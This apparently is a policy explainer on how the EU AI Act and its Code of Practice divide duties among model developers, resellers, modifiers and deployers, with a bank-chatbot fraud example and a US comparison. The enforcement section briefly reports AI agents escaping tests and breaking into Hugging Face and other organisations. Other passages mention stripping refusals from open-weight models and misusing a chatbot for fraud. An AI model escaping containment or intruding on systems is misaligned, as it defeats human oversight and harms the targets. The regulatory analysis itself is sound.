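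API resellers fall into the same gap. OpenRouter passes requests to models that carry their developers' names, so it is probably not a provider. A reseller that put its own name on someone else's model would come closer to being one, but a provider must also have developed the model or had it developed.

An application developer is normally a downstream provider, and also a deployer if it uses the product itself. It can occasionally take on the model developer's role. If the model developer clearly excludes the EU from its market, the Commission treats a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU as the model's provider. This means a small app maker could have the legal duties of a frontier lab.

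### Duties that come with a model

Providers must give downstream providers documentation describing what the model is for, its acceptable-use policy, how to integrate it and what kind of data it was trained on, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. These rules don't require downstream providers to send information back, such as a toymaker telling OpenAI that its users are children. When PIRG signed up, only Anthropic asked for this kind of information.

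Providers of models with systemic risk must also test their models, including by attacking them, and assess and reduce the risks. They must protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The shortest reporting deadline for signatories of a voluntary code is two days, according to the law firm BCLP. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some documentation duties unless their model has systemic risk.

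These stricter duties concern large-scale harm. The Commission's list covers chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A developer that has to plan for biological weapons might have no specific duty to plan for smaller harms such as invoice fraud.

### When changing a model moves the duties

A company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is met when the modification uses more than a third of the computation it took to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

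The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this threshold, which spares thousands of small companies that fine-tune models (train them a little further for a particular use). But computation is a poor measure of misuse risk, because someone can remove an open-weight model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that such changes can make rules on the original developer ineffective. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat someone as the provider of a model if they published it with its refusals removed, but it would have to show that the systemic risk had changed significantly.

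Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who repurposes an ordinary system for a use the Act classes as high-risk, such as deciding who gets credit, becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. So does anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it. The original provider loses that role but must help the new one, and amendments made in 2026 specify that this includes explaining the system's known limitations and the ways it fails. The original provider owes no such help if it clearly said that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of service may be enough.

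The same amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. They also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, from 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify what counts as an adequate safeguard. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail for models with systemic risk. Markus Anderljung, a co-author of the Misuse Chain paper, was one of the vice-chairs who helped draft the code's safety chapter. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies can show that they comply with the Act in other ways.

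Signatories promise to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, after allowing a safety margin. Otherwise they must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall it until they have reduced the risk. Their safeguards must withstand jailbreaks well enough for the risk involved. The chapter gives examples of safeguards, including filtering requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and limiting API access to vetted users at first, then widening it as monitoring shows how people use the model. OpenAI's Trusted Access and Anthropic's Project Glasswing both fit the last example.

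Signatories must keep monitoring a model after its release, including how it behaves in their own products. For products that other companies build, the chapter suggests methods such as incident forms, privacy-preserving logs and searches of public forums, but no single method is compulsory. Signatories must also give enough outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

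A developer is exempt from the chapter's rules on protecting a model from theft if a more capable model is openly downloadable. This makes sense, since a thief would gain little, but no similar exemption applies to refusals and filters.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta didn't sign. None of the Chinese developers whose open-weight models provide substitutes is on the Commission's list. Companies that didn't sign have the same legal duties if they put models on the EU market, but they haven't promised to meet them by following the code.

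The drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Model providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For models already on the EU market before August 2025, such as the GPT-4o that powered the Kumma bear, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

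*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other, about security, outside testing and monitoring, went to an unstated number of companies, including some of the most advanced developers.

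The Commission has since concentrated on OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during security tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, although officially it has only sent requests for information.

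These cases may reveal little about how the Commission will treat misuse, because no customer misused a model in them. Their outcome may depend on a research exemption, which some lawyers argue covers models under test. However, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment. The AI Office also has limited staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

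### Fraud through a bank's chatbot

Suppose a bank in Lisbon buys access to an American model through a cloud marketplace and builds a chatbot to answer customers' questions. A fraudster gets the chatbot to write payment requests in the bank's style and sends them to customers, some of whom pay.

| Company | Role under the Act | What it had to do |
|---|---|---|
| US model developer | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Document the model for the bank, assess and reduce large-scale risks |
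| Cloud host | None that clearly fits | Nothing specific under the rules for models |
| Bank | Provider and deployer of the chatbot | Tell customers that they are talking to an AI |

None of them clearly had a duty under the Act to prevent this fraud. The developer's duties concern systemic risks, and one bank's losses would hardly qualify. The host may have a contractual right to suspend the bank but has no evident legal duty to monitor it. The bank's chatbot is probably not high-risk. That classification depends on a system's intended purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of draft Commission guidelines, and answering customers' questions is not a listed use. Other laws, such as those on payments and data protection, may require much more of the bank.

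Small changes to the example would alter the duties. If a software company had built the chatbot and sold it to the bank, that company would be the provider and the bank would only be the deployer. If the bank used the chatbot to decide who could borrow money, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, although the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027. Fine-tuning the model on the bank's old customer emails would almost certainly fall far below the one-third threshold.

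A national authority would supervise the bank's chatbot, and the AI Office would supervise the model. If the developer's documentation had been inadequate, the bank could complain to the Commission through a channel for downstream providers. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the AI Office's public complaints tool excludes the duties of model providers, so a defrauded customer could not use it to complain about the documentation.

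### Rules for applications or for models

The main argument for putting duties on applications is that a company like the bank knows its customers, its chatbot's purpose and what a normal conversation looks like. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2024) quotes, argues that the creator of a general-purpose model cannot prevent every harmful use, just as the maker of a word processor cannot. Howard fears that if developers were liable for misuse, only large companies with well-funded legal teams could afford to develop models. He would instead regulate uses in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want defences mainly where attackers use the output. The EU's rules partly avoid Howard's objection because they require developers to assess and reduce large risks, not to guarantee that nobody misuses a model.

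Rules that cover only applications could make products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist company that adapts it. The two companies bargain over how to share the revenue, and each chooses how much to spend on safety and performance.

In an invented example without regulation, the developer adds 6 units of safety and the specialist adds 4, for a total of 10. The government then requires the specialist's finished product to reach 8. The product already exceeds this, but the developer now knows that the specialist must make up any shortfall. The developer cuts its contribution to 3, and the specialist raises its own to 5. The product's safety falls from 10 to 8, even though the specialist is doing more than before.

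In Fast Company's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while their suppliers have no duties. If the government sets suitable standards for both companies, each can invest knowing that the other must too, and in some versions of the model both also earn more. Laufer stresses that the model doesn't measure any existing law. Real developers also have reasons to keep spending on safety that don't depend on their customers' duties, such as fear of another order like the one against Fable 5.

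The EU has put duties on both layers, but most of those now in force fall on model developers because the high-risk rules have been delayed. That suits biological and cyber misuse, where a few companies control the capability. It leaves the bank's fraud largely uncovered, and the high-risk rules won't change that in 2027 unless the chatbot's purpose changes. Direct duties on everyone who adapts a model could cover more cases, but *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* points out that these companies are numerous and diverse, which would make the duties hard to enforce.

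### The American contrast

Congress has not passed a comparable law, and federal checks before a model's release are voluntary. The export order against Fable 5 took effect within hours, whereas the Commission had not opened formal proceedings four months after gaining its powers. But the European process gives companies advance notice of what the rules require.

Some American states have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, and New York has passed a similar law. Both laws focus on the companies that train frontier models and give cloud hosts and resellers no comparable role. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that American rules should extend this focus to all of a developer's activities, including how it guards against sabotage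 by insiders, instead of mainly covering the properties of each model. Such rules could apply to a model that escapes during testing, whether or not it was on the market.
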